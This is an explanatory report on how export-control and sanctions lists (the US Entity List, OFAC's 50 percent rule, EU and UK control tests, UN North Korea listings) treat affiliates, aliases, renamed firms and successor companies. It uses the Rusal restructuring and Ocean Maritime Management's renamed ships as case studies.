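# Export-control entity listings and how they handle affiliates, aliases and successor firms

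## How an entity list works and whom an entry covers

An entity list is a public register of foreign companies, institutions and people with which a government restricts trade. The best known is the US Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept since February 1997. BIS first used it to warn about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, and later extended it to parties whose activities run against US national security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to send a listed party any goods, software or technology that fall under US export controls, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

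An entity list restricts companies by name, but a listed firm can easily set up a subsidiary, rename itself, sell a division or lose its managers to a start-up that does the same work. Each time, officials have to decide whether the restriction applies to the resulting business, and exporters have to find out what they decided. An international AI agreement that placed duties on named developers would have the same problem.

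### What an entry contains

The Entity List is a table in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that govern exports of most US commercial goods and technology. Each row gives a country, the party's name with any aliases and addresses, a licence requirement, a licence review policy and a citation to the notice for the entry. In a 2024 copy from BIS, one row under Afghanistan names an individual at two addresses in Kabul, refers the reader to alternate addresses under Pakistan, requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR and sets a presumption of denial.

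Licence requirements differ from entry to entry. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated 10 November 2025), some entries cover all items subject to the export regulations, and others cover only those on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items. The broader requirement matters most for ordinary products, such as "EAR99" items, which are not on that list and can mostly be exported without a licence. They need one when the buyer's entry covers all items, according to BIS's *Entity List* web page. A footnote to an entry can also extend the requirement to goods made abroad, under a foreign direct product rule. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, both involved in producing high-performance computing chips, received such a footnote in September 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

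The licence requirement applies whenever the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end-user. It therefore applies to a shipment through a listed freight forwarder even if the goods are going to someone else. These rules do not in themselves forbid a business to buy from a listed company or a bank to wire it money. But BIS treats any dealing with a listed party as a "red flag", its term for a circumstance that should make an exporter investigate further before going ahead.

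### Who puts a company on the list

*Part 744* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules, sets broad grounds for listing. There must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Those acting on such a party's behalf can also be listed. The regulation's examples include supporting terrorists, supplying parts or finance for certain weapons, and obstructing an end-use check, which is an inspection of where exported goods went. A company can also be listed because its own government prevents these checks.

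The conduct that leads to a listing need not break US law or involve goods under US control, as BIS explained in *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008), the rule that widened the grounds to their present breadth. The one firm limit is that BIS may not use this ground to list a US person, and the Entity List contains none. A subsidiary that a listed Chinese manufacturer incorporates in Delaware therefore cannot receive its own entry.

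The End-User Review Committee decides whether to add, remove or modify entries. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department can propose a change, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding an entry requires a majority vote, and removing or modifying one requires unanimity. A department that disagrees with the outcome can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The two higher boards do not need unanimity, so they can approve a removal that a single department blocked in the committee.

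A company gets no hearing before it is listed. Commenters asked for one in 2008, but BIS declined, reasoning that a listed party can argue its case afterwards. To do so, the company submits a written request in English with supporting documents, and the entry stays in force in the meantime. Removal requires the committee's approval and a published notice. If the request is denied, the company has no administrative appeal.

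Oddly, the voting rule makes it harder to add a renamed company's new name to its existing entry than to list that name separately. As the procedure is worded, adding an alias modifies the entry and so requires a unanimous vote, while a new entry requires only a majority. The committee does have a standing duty to check whether names and addresses are accurate and complete and whether it should add or remove affiliates, meaning companies tied to a listed one by ownership. BIS created that duty in 2008, after commenters asked it to supply known aliases and to correct entries whose names or affiliations had changed.

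### Branches, subsidiaries, parents and sister companies

Commenters in 2008 also asked whether an entry covered a listed firm's affiliates, and BIS promised guidance. It settled on the legally distinct standard, under which an entry covers only the named company and whatever is legally part of it.

Suppose BIS lists a drone maker in Shenzhen. The licence requirement also applies to the drone maker's branch in Chengdu, even if the branch trades under a different name, because the branch is not a separate legal entity. A separately incorporated subsidiary is, so exporters may supply it without an Entity List licence, even if the drone maker owns all its shares, provided the goods are not destined for the drone maker itself. The requirement does not apply to the drone maker's holding company, unless the entry states otherwise, or to a sister company under the same holding company. The only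 branches and divisions that BIS exempts are the hospitals and medical centres of India's Department of Atomic Energy, which it never intended to restrict.

An exporter that knows its customer is affiliated with a listed entity should still check that the customer is a separate legal entity and that the goods will stay with it. If in doubt, the exporter can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

This standard lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended entries to foreign companies in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 and prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), so the legally distinct standard applies again until then. Someone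 who looks up the regulation could easily miss the suspension, because the eCFR text of July 2026 still included the suspended ownership paragraph.

### A sales office in another country

Whether an entry follows a branch across a border is less clear than it ought to be, because BIS has given two answers.

In the preamble to the Affiliates Rule, BIS wrote that an entry had until then covered related entities that were not legally distinct and were "located in that same country". In its example, a firm listed under China has a sales office in Malaysia. Before the rule, the entry did not cover that office unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that an item sent there was intended for the Chinese firm. Only three entries on the list had carried a worldwide requirement.

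Law firms took this at face value. K&L Gates' *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach of Entity List Export Controls* (2025) treats the foreign sales office as a loophole that BIS had closed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* quotes a BIS FAQ from the same autumn that uses the same Malaysian example, but the firm found the point only in a compliance table in the preamble and invited readers to say where it appears in the regulations themselves.

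The FAQs that BIS issued on 10 November 2025, the day the suspension began, no longer include the Malaysian example. BIS describes branches and operating divisions as "by definition, part of the listed entity", without mentioning borders. In a separate answer, it tells exporters to apply an entry to the listed party "regardless of their location".

The two can be reconciled by reading the answer about location narrowly, but the wider reading is better today. The regulation requires a licence when a listed entity is party to the transaction, and its text sets no territorial limit on that requirement. A Malaysian branch that signs a purchase order signs for the Chinese company, because the branch is not a separate legal person. The FAQs are also the later document, and BIS wrote them for the standard now in force. The narrow reading does have some support. The answer about location responds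 to a question about a party whose address differs from the one on the list, and BIS may have had moves within a country in mind. BIS also files entries by country and sometimes puts a party's foreign addresses under a second country.

Some doubt remains because the suspension did not withdraw BIS's account of its earlier practice, so a careful exporter would apply for a licence or ask for an opinion. If the Malaysian office is a separately incorporated subsidiary, the entry does not cover it on either reading.

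### Names and addresses

Aliases are easy to handle because every name in an entry carries the same restrictions as the main one. If an exporter's customer appears in an entry as an alias, that customer is a listed party.

A customer name that nearly matches a listed party's name is a red flag. BIS advises comparing the customer's address, officers, line of business and contact details with what is known about the listed party. It treats small differences between addresses as immaterial. The examples below are fictitious and come from BIS.

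| An address | A second version that counts as a match | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopewell Building, 123 Queens Road East, Hong Kong | Hopewell Building, 123 Queens Street East, Hong Kong | Type of road |
| Suite 3, 4/F, 123 Main Street, Hong Kong | Room 03, 4th Floor, 123 Main Street, Hong Kong | Style of room and floor number |
| Suite 2, Commodore Building, 123 FaYuen Street, Hong Kong | Suite 2, Commodore Building, 123 Fa-Yuan Street, Hong Kong | Spelling of the road |
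| Room 4, 10/F, Commodore Building, 123 FaYuen Street, Mongkok, Hong Kong | Room 4, 10/F, 123 FaYuen Street, Mongkok, Hong Kong | Missing building name |

An exporter who cannot confidently rule out a match has to assume one.

Sometimes a customer has a clearly different name but shares an address with a listed company. This too is only a red flag, so the exporter can ship once it has satisfied itself that the customer is not the listed company under another name and does not intend to pass the goods on to that company.

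It loses that discretion if BIS has listed the address itself. BIS can do this when several listed parties share the premises, or when it knows where diversion is happening but not who is behind it. It has in mind addresses such as those of logistics companies and of corporate secretarial firms, where many companies are registered but do not work. Every purchaser, consignee or end-user at a listed address needs a licence for the items in question, whatever its name and even if its business is legitimate. The owner or operator of the address can ask BIS to remove it from the list, for instance after starting to screen clients.

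An address entry is crude, but it can cover new shell companies that a company entry would miss. If a listed trader registers a new shell company in the same office suite every few months, BIS does not need to learn each new name. However, the trader can avoid the address entry by renting the suite next door. A company entry still applies after the company moves, but it does not cover a new company at the old address.

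### Agents, fronts and shells

A legally distinct affiliate of a listed party may buy for itself but not on the listed party's behalf. If an affiliate, or a company with no ownership tie, acts as an agent, front or shell to get a listed party goods it could not otherwise obtain, BIS considers that the company is probably violating General Prohibition 10 and the ban on causing, aiding or abetting a violation.

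General Prohibition 10 bars people from proceeding with a transaction when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The matching enforcement provision, as BIS publishes it, covers buying, storing, selling, transporting, financing, forwarding or otherwise servicing the item, and negotiating to help with any of these. Each is a violation only if the person has that knowledge. By contrast, BIS enforces the licence requirement for an ordinary sale to a listed company on a strict liability basis. A seller that ships to a listed company without a licence has broken the rule even if it never recognised the customer, and its ignorance affects only the size of the penalty.

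The law treats listed parties and unlisted fronts differently because a seller can find the former on a public list but not the latter. When the buyer is a front, the legal test is therefore what the seller understood about the deal. A seller can't avoid that test by ignoring warning signs, because the regulatory definition of knowledge, quoted in a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, includes awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists and allows such awareness to be inferred from conscious disregard of known facts. Red flags can therefore be evidence of knowledge. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance instructs exporters to look for abnormal circumstances that suggest an inappropriate destination or user, and a seller who noticed several and shipped anyway will struggle to plead ignorance.

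Because proving what a seller knew is slow, BIS can instead notify an exporter that it needs a licence to sell specified items to a particular customer, on the grounds that there is an unacceptable risk that the customer is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed party. The exporter then needs the licence whatever it believes about the customer. But BIS can send this notice to a single exporter, and a competitor that has not received it may keep selling in good faith. To warn all exporters, the committee has to add the customer to the list.

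### The Treasury's list

The Entity List is separate from the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs, though people often confuse the two. An SDN designation blocks a party's property, so US persons anywhere and anyone acting within the United States must freeze it, report it to OFAC and avoid dealings that involve it, unless OFAC has authorised the dealings or an exemption applies. The designation automatically extends to companies at least half owned by blocked persons. The Entity List restricts only what a listed company can receive, not its bank accounts or sales. But its restrictions apply to the goods wherever they are, so they also bind a trader in Dubai who re-exports an American component and has no other link to the United States. Some parties are on both lists, and anyone selling to such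 a party needs whatever authorisation its Entity List entry requires, even if OFAC has approved the transaction.

### Four ways for a company to change

Under the legally distinct standard, a new subsidiary is outside its parent's entry from the day it is incorporated, as long as it buys on its own account. BIS can add the subsidiary by name only after discovering that it exists.

A listed company that changes its name is still the same legal person, so the entry still applies to it. But an exporter's screening software that searches for the old name can miss the new one. Strict liability makes the exporter responsible for the violation, but it doesn't bring back controlled chips that have already left the country.

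Whether an entry follows a business when it is sold depends on how the parties structure the sale. If buyers acquire the shares of a listed company, the entry stays with that company under its new owners until the committee votes unanimously to remove it. If they instead set up a separate company and move the listed company's factory, patents and staff into it, the entry stays with the listed company.

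The hardest case is a new firm founded by people from a listed company, since there may be no shareholding to trace or asset sale to examine. BIS applies an employer's restrictions to its employees while they work there. Once they leave, BIS treats their past employment as a red flag, but their new company starts without an entry. To restrict the new company, the committee needs facts about its activities or evidence that it is acting for the old one.

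## The US Treasury's 50 percent rule and the Rusal restructuring

Since February 2008, OFAC has automatically extended SDN designations to companies at least half owned by blocked persons. Its *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* bases this rule on the idea that someone who owns that much of a company, "directly or indirectly", has an interest in everything the company owns. A sanctioned businessman therefore can't avoid the sanctions by registering a wholly owned company in Cyprus, because US persons may not deal with it from its first day.

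The guidance did not cover companies that several blocked persons own together. According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC informally advised that it did not add their stakes together, so two blocked partners with 40 percent each could keep their company outside the rule. OFAC reversed this on 13 August 2014. Under its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it "in the aggregate", whether or not they act together.

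Both versions of the rule disregard control, except in a few sanctions programmes such as those on Cuba and Sudan. If a blocked person controls a company but owns only 30 percent of its shares, the company is not automatically blocked. OFAC only advises US persons to be cautious with the company, since OFAC may list it later.

### The arithmetic

The difficult word in the rule is "indirectly", which OFAC defines as ownership through companies that blocked persons own 50 percent or more. Applying the rule means starting at the top of the ownership chain and working down. If blocked persons own at least half of a company, that company is blocked and its whole stake in the next company counts; otherwise, none of it counts.

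Multiplying the percentages would instead give the blocked person's economic share, the part of the profits that would eventually reach them. In the examples below, X and Y are blocked persons and the other shareholders are not.

| Who owns what | Economic share of blocked persons in the last company | Share that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 30% of A, and Y owns 25% of A | 55% | 55% | A is blocked (before August 2014 it was not) |
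| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% | 50% | B is blocked |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and A and B each own 50% of C | 25% | 0% | C is not blocked |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns 100% of B | 49% | 0% | B is not blocked |
| X owns 100% of A and 40% of B; A owns 40% of C, and B owns 60% of C | 64% | 40% | C is not blocked |

X would receive a quarter of the profits in both the second and third examples, but only one of the companies is blocked. With a longer chain, X's share of a blocked company can be even smaller. If X owns half of A, A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, then C is blocked although X's economic share is 12.5 percent.

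The last example comes from *That Depends on What the Definition of 50 Percent Is* (2009), a post by the lawyer Clif Burns on Export Law Blog, which reached the opposite result. Burns multiplied the percentages and concluded that the company was blocked, even though the sanctioned owner might not control it. By the same method, a chain of two 51 percent stakes came to 26 percent and seemed to fall outside the rule. A commenter who signed as a former OFAC employee objected that someone with 51 percent at each level can direct every company in the chain. OFAC's definition fits the commenter's view. The rule is about ownership, but OFAC calculates it by following the chain of majority stakes, which usually also give control.

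The rule depends on ownership figures, which are often poor. OpenSanctions, which publishes a database for screening customers, marks companies that sanctioned persons own but does not apply the 50 percent threshold. It explains in *Down the ownership chain* (2026) that reliable percentages are rare in most of the countries where they matter. Russia's company register used to be a good source, but the Russian government has cut the reporting duties of companies under foreign sanctions (OpenSanctions, 2025).

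In 2009 OFAC told banks to check who owned their own customers, but it did not expect a bank that only passed on a wire transfer to research the ownership of non-customers named in it. The bank is still responsible if it already has information showing that one of them is blocked.

### Rusal and Oleg Deripaska

The Russian industrialist Oleg Deripaska held his aluminium business through a chain of this kind. He owned about 70 percent of En+ Group, a holding company that owned the power company EuroSibEnergo and controlled Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. On 6 April 2018 OFAC listed Deripaska and all three companies by name. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Treasury Department (2018) explained that OFAC had listed En+ because Deripaska owned or controlled it, and Rusal because En+ owned or controlled it. Deripaska's direct stake in Rusal was only 0.01 percent.

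The Moscow Times reported that Rusal was among the largest companies the United States had ever listed and that its shares plummeted. The price of aluminium rose sharply over the following weeks. Rusal subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica, Guinea and elsewhere faced closure, which OFAC averted by issuing general licences, standing permissions for specified dealings with a blocked party. The Treasury mainly wanted to reduce Deripaska's ownership and end his control, rather than to target the companies, and it negotiated with them for eight months over how to do so.

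The companies had to reduce Deripaska's stake in En+ below 50 percent and end his control. If he had kept half of En+, the 50 percent rule would have kept it blocked even after OFAC removed its name from the list. Selling shares would not have been enough, because OFAC could also list a company for being under his control.

Deripaska's stake in En+ fell to 44.95 percent through three transactions, none of which paid him cash. VTB, a Russian state bank, took En+ shares that companies he controlled had pledged as collateral. The Swiss commodity trader Glencore exchanged its Rusal shares for a stake in En+, and Deripaska gave another block of shares to a charitable foundation. En+ was to hold 56.88 percent of Rusal, giving him an economic share in Rusal of about 25.6 percent (0.4495 × 0.5688). That is slightly more than X's share in the second example above, where the company is blocked. Rusal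 could leave the list because Deripaska's stake in En+ had dropped below 50 percent.

Most of the agreement was about control, which does not count under the 50 percent rule. Deripaska could vote no more than 35 percent of En+ shares. The votes on his remaining shares went to a trust that had to vote with the majority of the other shareholders. Independent third parties received the votes of VTB and of shareholders with family or professional ties to him. He could nominate at most four of the twelve En+ directors and none at Rusal, whose chairman had to resign. En+ and Rusal also had to send OFAC their board minutes and quarterly reports, and to certify every month that they were complying. OFAC could list them again if they broke the terms.

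### The dispute in Congress

A 2017 sanctions law gave Congress 30 days to block the deal. Defenders and critics mostly agreed on the deal's terms but disagreed about whether they would work. According to the Congressional Record's *Disapproving the President's Proposal to Take an Action* (2019), Senator Mike Crapo compared the deal to a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company escapes punishment as long as it keeps its promises. Crapo also warned that continued sanctions might lead the Kremlin to nationalise Rusal. Senator Bob Menendez replied that Deripaska would remain the largest shareholder, with a third of the board and a network of associates and relatives who also held shares. Menendez also objected that handing shares to VTB would pay off a large debt for Deripaska.

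The most specific objection came from Representative Jim Himes in the House, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Disapproval of President's Proposal Relating to Application of Certain Sanctions* (2019). He pointed out that 35 percent of the votes can be enough to control a company, and that affiliates of Deripaska would own a further 28 percent. The Treasury answered that independent people would vote those shares, but Himes had asked three times who they were and had not been told.

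The question mattered even more than Himes suggested. Other shareholders owned 55.05 percent of En+, and the affiliates' 28 percent block was about half of that. The trust had to vote Deripaska's surplus shares with the majority of the other shareholders, so whoever voted the affiliates' shares could heavily influence the trust's vote too. The agreement sharply limited Deripaska if these people were independent, but if they took his instructions, he could control well over half the votes while owning less than half the company. The 50 percent rule could not have covered this arrangement, because it adds up only the stakes of blocked persons. His relatives were not blocked merely because they were related to him, and VTB was then under narrower sanctions that restricted its access to finance.

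Senators voted 57 to 42 to end debate on a resolution against the deal, according to The Moscow Times' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska* (2019). Eleven Republicans joined the Democrats, but the resolution needed 60 votes to advance. The House passed its own version the next day, but it had no effect without the Senate. OFAC removed the three companies from the list on 27 January 2019.

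Critics never showed that Deripaska still ran the companies, but the Treasury published too little for outsiders to rule it out. The agreement gave OFAC information about the companies that it would not have had under the 50 percent rule alone. However, negotiating it took most of a year for a single corporate group, whose managers were eager to leave the list and willing to hand over their board minutes. Few other listed companies are likely to cooperate as much.

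### Control in EU and UK law

An objection like Himes's would have legal force in the European Union and the United Kingdom even without a new listing, because both freeze the assets of companies that a sanctioned person controls, as well as those the person owns.

The EU adds stakes together much as OFAC does. In an example The Insider cites, two sanctioned shareholders with 30 and 25 percent together count as owners of the company. The EU's control test covers other kinds of power, such as the right to appoint most of the board. Nicolazzo and Anastasio (2024) point out in *Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques* that businesses differ over how to apply the test despite official guidelines, and that each member state enforces it separately.

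The UK's Russia regulations of 2019 contain two tests. A sanctioned person meets the first by holding more than 50 percent of a company's shares or voting rights, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of its board. A stake of exactly 50 percent is therefore enough for OFAC but not for this test. The second test is much looser, and a person meets it if one can reasonably expect that they could, if they chose, have the company's affairs run as they wished, by whatever means.

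In October 2023, the Court of Appeal in London showed how far those words might reach in Mints v National Bank Trust. National Bank Trust, which belongs to Russia's central bank, was suing the businessman Boris Mints and others over an alleged fraud. The bank was not on the UK list, but the defendants argued that it was controlled by President Putin or the central bank's governor, who were both listed. The court let the case continue on other grounds. Sir Julian Flaux, who gave the leading judgment, nevertheless thought that one or the other did control the bank, and that a person could control a company through political office. If that meant Putin controlled every company in Russia, he said, it was for the government and Parliament to change the wording.

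Mr Justice Foxton took a narrower view in the High Court six weeks later, in Litasco v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa. Litasco, a Swiss oil trader owned by Russia's Lukoil, was claiming money from a customer, who argued that Putin controlled Litasco and that paying it would breach sanctions. Foxton rejected this argument because he read the test as concerning influence that a sanctioned person already has over a company, so it was not enough that Putin could take control of Litasco if he decided to. That same month, the UK government published guidance saying it does not presume that a sanctioned official controls a private company merely because the company is based in the official's country.

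The Litasco reading is more workable, since the broadest reading of Mints would require a bank to treat even a Russian bakery as controlled by Putin. But Flaux's remarks on control in Mints were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind other courts, and Litasco is a first-instance judgment. Even on the narrower reading, a supplier needs to know who gives instructions inside a company, and share registers do not record that. Under the US rule, a supplier with reliable ownership figures can usually calculate the answer, but a sanctioned owner can also calculate it and sell just enough shares to fall below 50 percent.

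### Owners who sold down or moved their shares

Many Russian owners did so in 2022. Vadim Moshkovich cut his stake in the farming group Ros Agro to below 50 percent before he was sanctioned, according to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine. The fertiliser billionaire Dmitry Mazepin gave up his majority in his company Uralchem a few days after he was sanctioned. Hollingsworth (2022) reports that one of his long-standing fellow directors received 48 percent of the company and another received 4 percent.

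At Alfa-Bank's parent company, a larger block of shares had to be transferred because of the aggregation rule. The sanctions research firm Kharon found that the stake of Andrei Kosogov, a business partner who was not under sanctions, rose from 3.9 percent to about 41 percent in March 2022. The sanctioned shareholders Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven kept 32 and 12.4 percent, for a combined 44.4 percent, just under the 50 percent threshold.

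Elena Shvetsova of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow followed the 125 people on the 2024 Forbes list of Russian billionaires from February 2022 to January 2025. According to Russia.Post's *Study Explores How Russian Billionaires Have Navigated Sanctions* (2026), 62 percent of those under the toughest sanctions had transferred assets to affiliated persons, compared with 15 percent of those under none. The first group is small, since only 37 of the billionaires faced the toughest US measures. Governments also tended to sanction the richest, who had more foreign assets to protect, and Shvetsova accepts that sanctions were not the only cause.

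Nicolazzo and Anastasio studied companies instead of people. They matched names on the EU and US lists to Orbis, a commercial database of company records, and found that 342 sanctioned parties had links to 9,866 European companies in December 2021. They put 1,871 of these companies above the 50 percent mark and another 819 between 25 and 50 percent.

The first number overstates how many companies sanctioned persons owned. The paper places 1,090 companies above 50 percent because of parties on the EU list, yet it reports only 50 companies in which those parties held any shares. Nearly all the rest must be companies whose majority owner had a sanctioned person on its board. A board seat may amount to control, but it is not ownership under the 50 percent rule.

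Nicolazzo and Anastasio compared the ownership of eight companies in December 2021 and September 2022. In three, a politician had passed the shares to relatives or associates. The other five changes were more elaborate. For instance, a Swiss company that an industrialist had held through Cyprus ended up with several Cypriot owners, one linked to a family member and the others held by trustees. Nicolazzo and Anastasio selected the eight companies for close study, so the cases illustrate methods but can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

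Ownership can also become harder to see without changing. John Gallemore, Jinhwan Kim and two colleagues traced 71 companies controlled by Russian oligarchs and about 1,800 affiliates. Gelfand (2026), in *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs*, reports that the share of affiliates incorporated in tax havens rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 30 percent in 2023. That period began before the first sanctions over Ukraine, so the overall rise is weak evidence of evasion. A comparison among sanctioned firms provides stronger evidence. Those operating in EU countries that made companies disclose their real owners increased their number of tax-haven subsidiaries by 55 to 200 percent relative to those that faced no such rules. The researchers also found 632 subsidiaries of the oil company Rosneft, whose annual report listed 22.

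None of these studies counts how many owners cut their stakes to just below 50 percent. They do support the broader conclusion that sanctioned owners often pass assets to people they trust and move companies to places where ownership is hard to trace. An owner who can rely on a nephew or an old colleague can give up the whole stake on paper instead of stopping at 49 percent.

### Sham transfers

OFAC does not recognize a transfer that exists only on paper. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) advises looking past legal form to whether the blocked person has really given up the property. Warning signs include a price no unrelated party would accept, a buyer who is a relative or has no experience in the business, and a sale close to the date of the listing. No single sign is decisive.

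The Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company, Sentimare, to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his four young children, which left him with no stake on paper. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through US banks. It did not list Sentimare and the foundations by name until June 2024. OFAC also penalizes those who help sanctioned people. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, nearly $216 million, mainly for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew, whom the firm knew to be a proxy.

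Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 guidance changes. Davis Polk argues that it erodes the bright line between ownership and control, while Hughes Hubbard, in *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), sees no new compliance expectations. Hughes Hubbard is right about the form, since OFAC describes the guidance as explanatory and without the force of law, but Davis Polk has the stronger argument about its practical effect. Suppose a sanctioned founder owns 45 percent of a company and still chooses its managers. If the founder never owned more, the company is not blocked. If the founder owned 60 percent until last year and then sold 15 percent to a cousin, a bank has to ask whether the sale was real, and the founder's continued role is evidence that it was not. The founder's current stake is the same in both cases, so the bank also needs to know the company's history.

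The same reasoning can apply to a successor firm. OFAC describes a company sanctioned for drug trafficking whose business continued in a newly incorporated company with a different name and new nominal owners. Because OFAC regards the handover as a sham, the old company keeps its interest in the property, which stays blocked without a new listing. This is so even though a search of the SDN List for the new name would have found nothing and blocked persons nominally owned none of the new company.

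## United Nations lists: renamed ships and renamed organisations

OFAC can declare a transfer a sham on its own authority, but governments that keep a list together must first agree that the new company is really the old one. The United Nations Security Council keeps several such lists, which are the closest existing model for a list under an international agreement.

### How the Council lists a party

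The Council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten elected ones. When it imposes sanctions, it sets out the measures in a resolution and usually creates a committee to decide whom they apply to. The Council created the committee on North Korea through resolution 1718 in 2006, and it also set up one for al-Qaida and the Taliban. All fifteen Council members sit on each committee.

A government proposes a party and submits its reasons, and the party goes on the list if no committee member objects by a deadline. Because the committees decide by consensus, any member can block an addition, even an elected member with no veto in the Council. India first proposed listing Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, in 2009, but China blocked the listing until May 2019. The full Council can bypass a committee by listing a party in a resolution, which takes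 nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

Unlike the End-User Review Committee, a UN committee must agree unanimously to add a party. It normally must also agree unanimously to remove one, so its list changes slowly in both directions. Removals from the al-Qaida list have been an exception since 2011. An independent Ombudsperson reviews requests, and a recommendation to remove a party takes effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council.

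The Security Council imposes sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to order measures against threats to peace. Its listings bind every UN member because Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. A state must therefore freeze a listed party's assets even if it had no seat on the Council and disagrees with the listing.

States must apply the sanctions, and they need their own laws to bind banks and ports. The European Union gave effect to new North Korea listings within two days in March 2016, according to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual (2016), but many states do little. In 2009 the Security Council set up a Panel of Experts to investigate how states were applying the North Korea sanctions. According to its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), by early 2016 only 42 of 193 UN members had reported on how they were carrying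 out a 2013 resolution, and 90 had never reported on any of the North Korea resolutions.

### Ocean Maritime Management

In July 2013 Panama stopped the Chong Chon Gang, a North Korean freighter carrying hidden arms from Cuba. Ocean Maritime Management (OMM), then North Korea's largest shipping company, had played a key role in arranging the voyage. The committee listed OMM on 28 July 2014.

OMM controlled 14 active ships on that day, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015). By 10 December, 13 of them had new names and new registered owners. Each new owner was a single-ship company whose name came from the ship's new name. Two other companies, Haejin and Yongjin, took over management of 11 of the ships. The Panel's records for five of the 13 show these changes.

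| Ship's permanent number | Name before the listing | New name | New registered owner | Owner incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7937317 | Chong Chon Gang | Tong Hung San | Tonghungsan Shipping | 12 June 2014 |
| 8606173 | Ryong Gun Bong | Chol Ryong | Cholryong Shipping | 18 June 2014 |
| 8132835 | Am Nok Gang | Tae Ryong Gang | Taeryonggang Shipping | 2 July 2014 |
| 8405270 | Hwang Gum San 2 | Hui Chon | Huichon Shipping | 5 August 2014 |
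| 8829555 | Po Thong Gang | O Rang | Orang Shipping | 10 September 2014 |

The first three of these owners, along with Haejin and Yongjin, already existed when the committee listed OMM. The listing came a year after the seizure in Panama, so North Korea had time to anticipate it.

The Panel's table of the 13 ships records no changes of flag, and the new owners all had addresses in Pyongyang. North Korea did reflag other ships, which made port inspections less likely. The Panel separately named 15 ships that might be sailing for North Korea under the flags of Cambodia, Mongolia and other countries.

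The Panel could follow the renamed ships because each has an IMO number, named after the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The number stays with the hull through every change of name, flag and owner until the ship is scrapped. North Korea's embassy in London had reported the new names to the IMO, so anyone who searched the database for the ships' numbers would find them.

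It was harder to prove that OMM still ran the ships. The Panel's fullest evidence concerned the Mu Du Bong, the one ship that kept its name. It had run aground on a reef off Mexico two weeks before the listing. Its registered owner was Mudubong Shipping, but port inspectors had recorded OMM as owner or operator in several years, and a contract from May 2014 named OMM as manager. Before and after the listing, the captain took instructions from an e-mail address used by OMM's representative in Bangkok, who called himself Steven Lee. The Thai firm that employed him answered that Mudubong Shipping, not OMM, had asked for its help.

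Most governments accepted such answers. Twelve of the 14 ships visited or came near foreign ports in the months after the listing, and foreign inspectors boarded six, but the Panel knew of no state that had frozen any of them. In March 2015 the Hui Chon sheltered from bad weather in Japanese waters for four days. Japan told the Panel that it had no legal grounds to detain a ship that never entered one of its ports.

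The Panel argued that states already had a duty to freeze the ships, because the sanctions also covered anyone acting for OMM or helping it evade them. Russia replied in January 2016 that it had no evidence of the connection and would apply the measures to the new companies once the committee had listed them. The Panel's reading of the resolutions was better, but it could not make states follow it. Under Russia's approach, fifteen governments would have to agree to list each new shipowner, even though North Korea could register another in a few weeks.

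OMM also kept acquiring ships after it disappeared from the IMO database. Mirae, a partner based in China, had failed to pay for ships it was chartering, and the ships' foreign owners had Chinese courts seize two of them. North Korea then detained other ships belonging to the same owners, supposedly for tax evasion. In a settlement in December 2014, the owners gave up the two seized ships and a third one, and Mirae's debts were cancelled. The North Korean negotiator was a transport ministry official who had until recently been OMM's representative in Singapore. The Panel concluded that the ministry controlled OMM, which would mean that the ministry lost little more than the use of a company name when OMM was listed.

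### Listing the ships themselves

The Council changed its method after North Korea's fourth nuclear test. Resolution 2270 of 2 March 2016 lists 31 ships in an annex, which the Council declared to be OMM's "economic resources" and therefore subject to the asset freeze. The resolution, as reproduced by the Hong Kong Marine Department, also bars a ship from port if a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a listed party directly or indirectly controls it.

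Port officials could now identify a listed ship by comparing the number on its hull with the numbers in the annex, without having to work out who was behind a company in Pyongyang. The Philippines detained one of the ships, the Jin Teng, within days. The UN Panel of Experts' next annual report, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017), found that states had succeeded in keeping the listed ships out of foreign ports.

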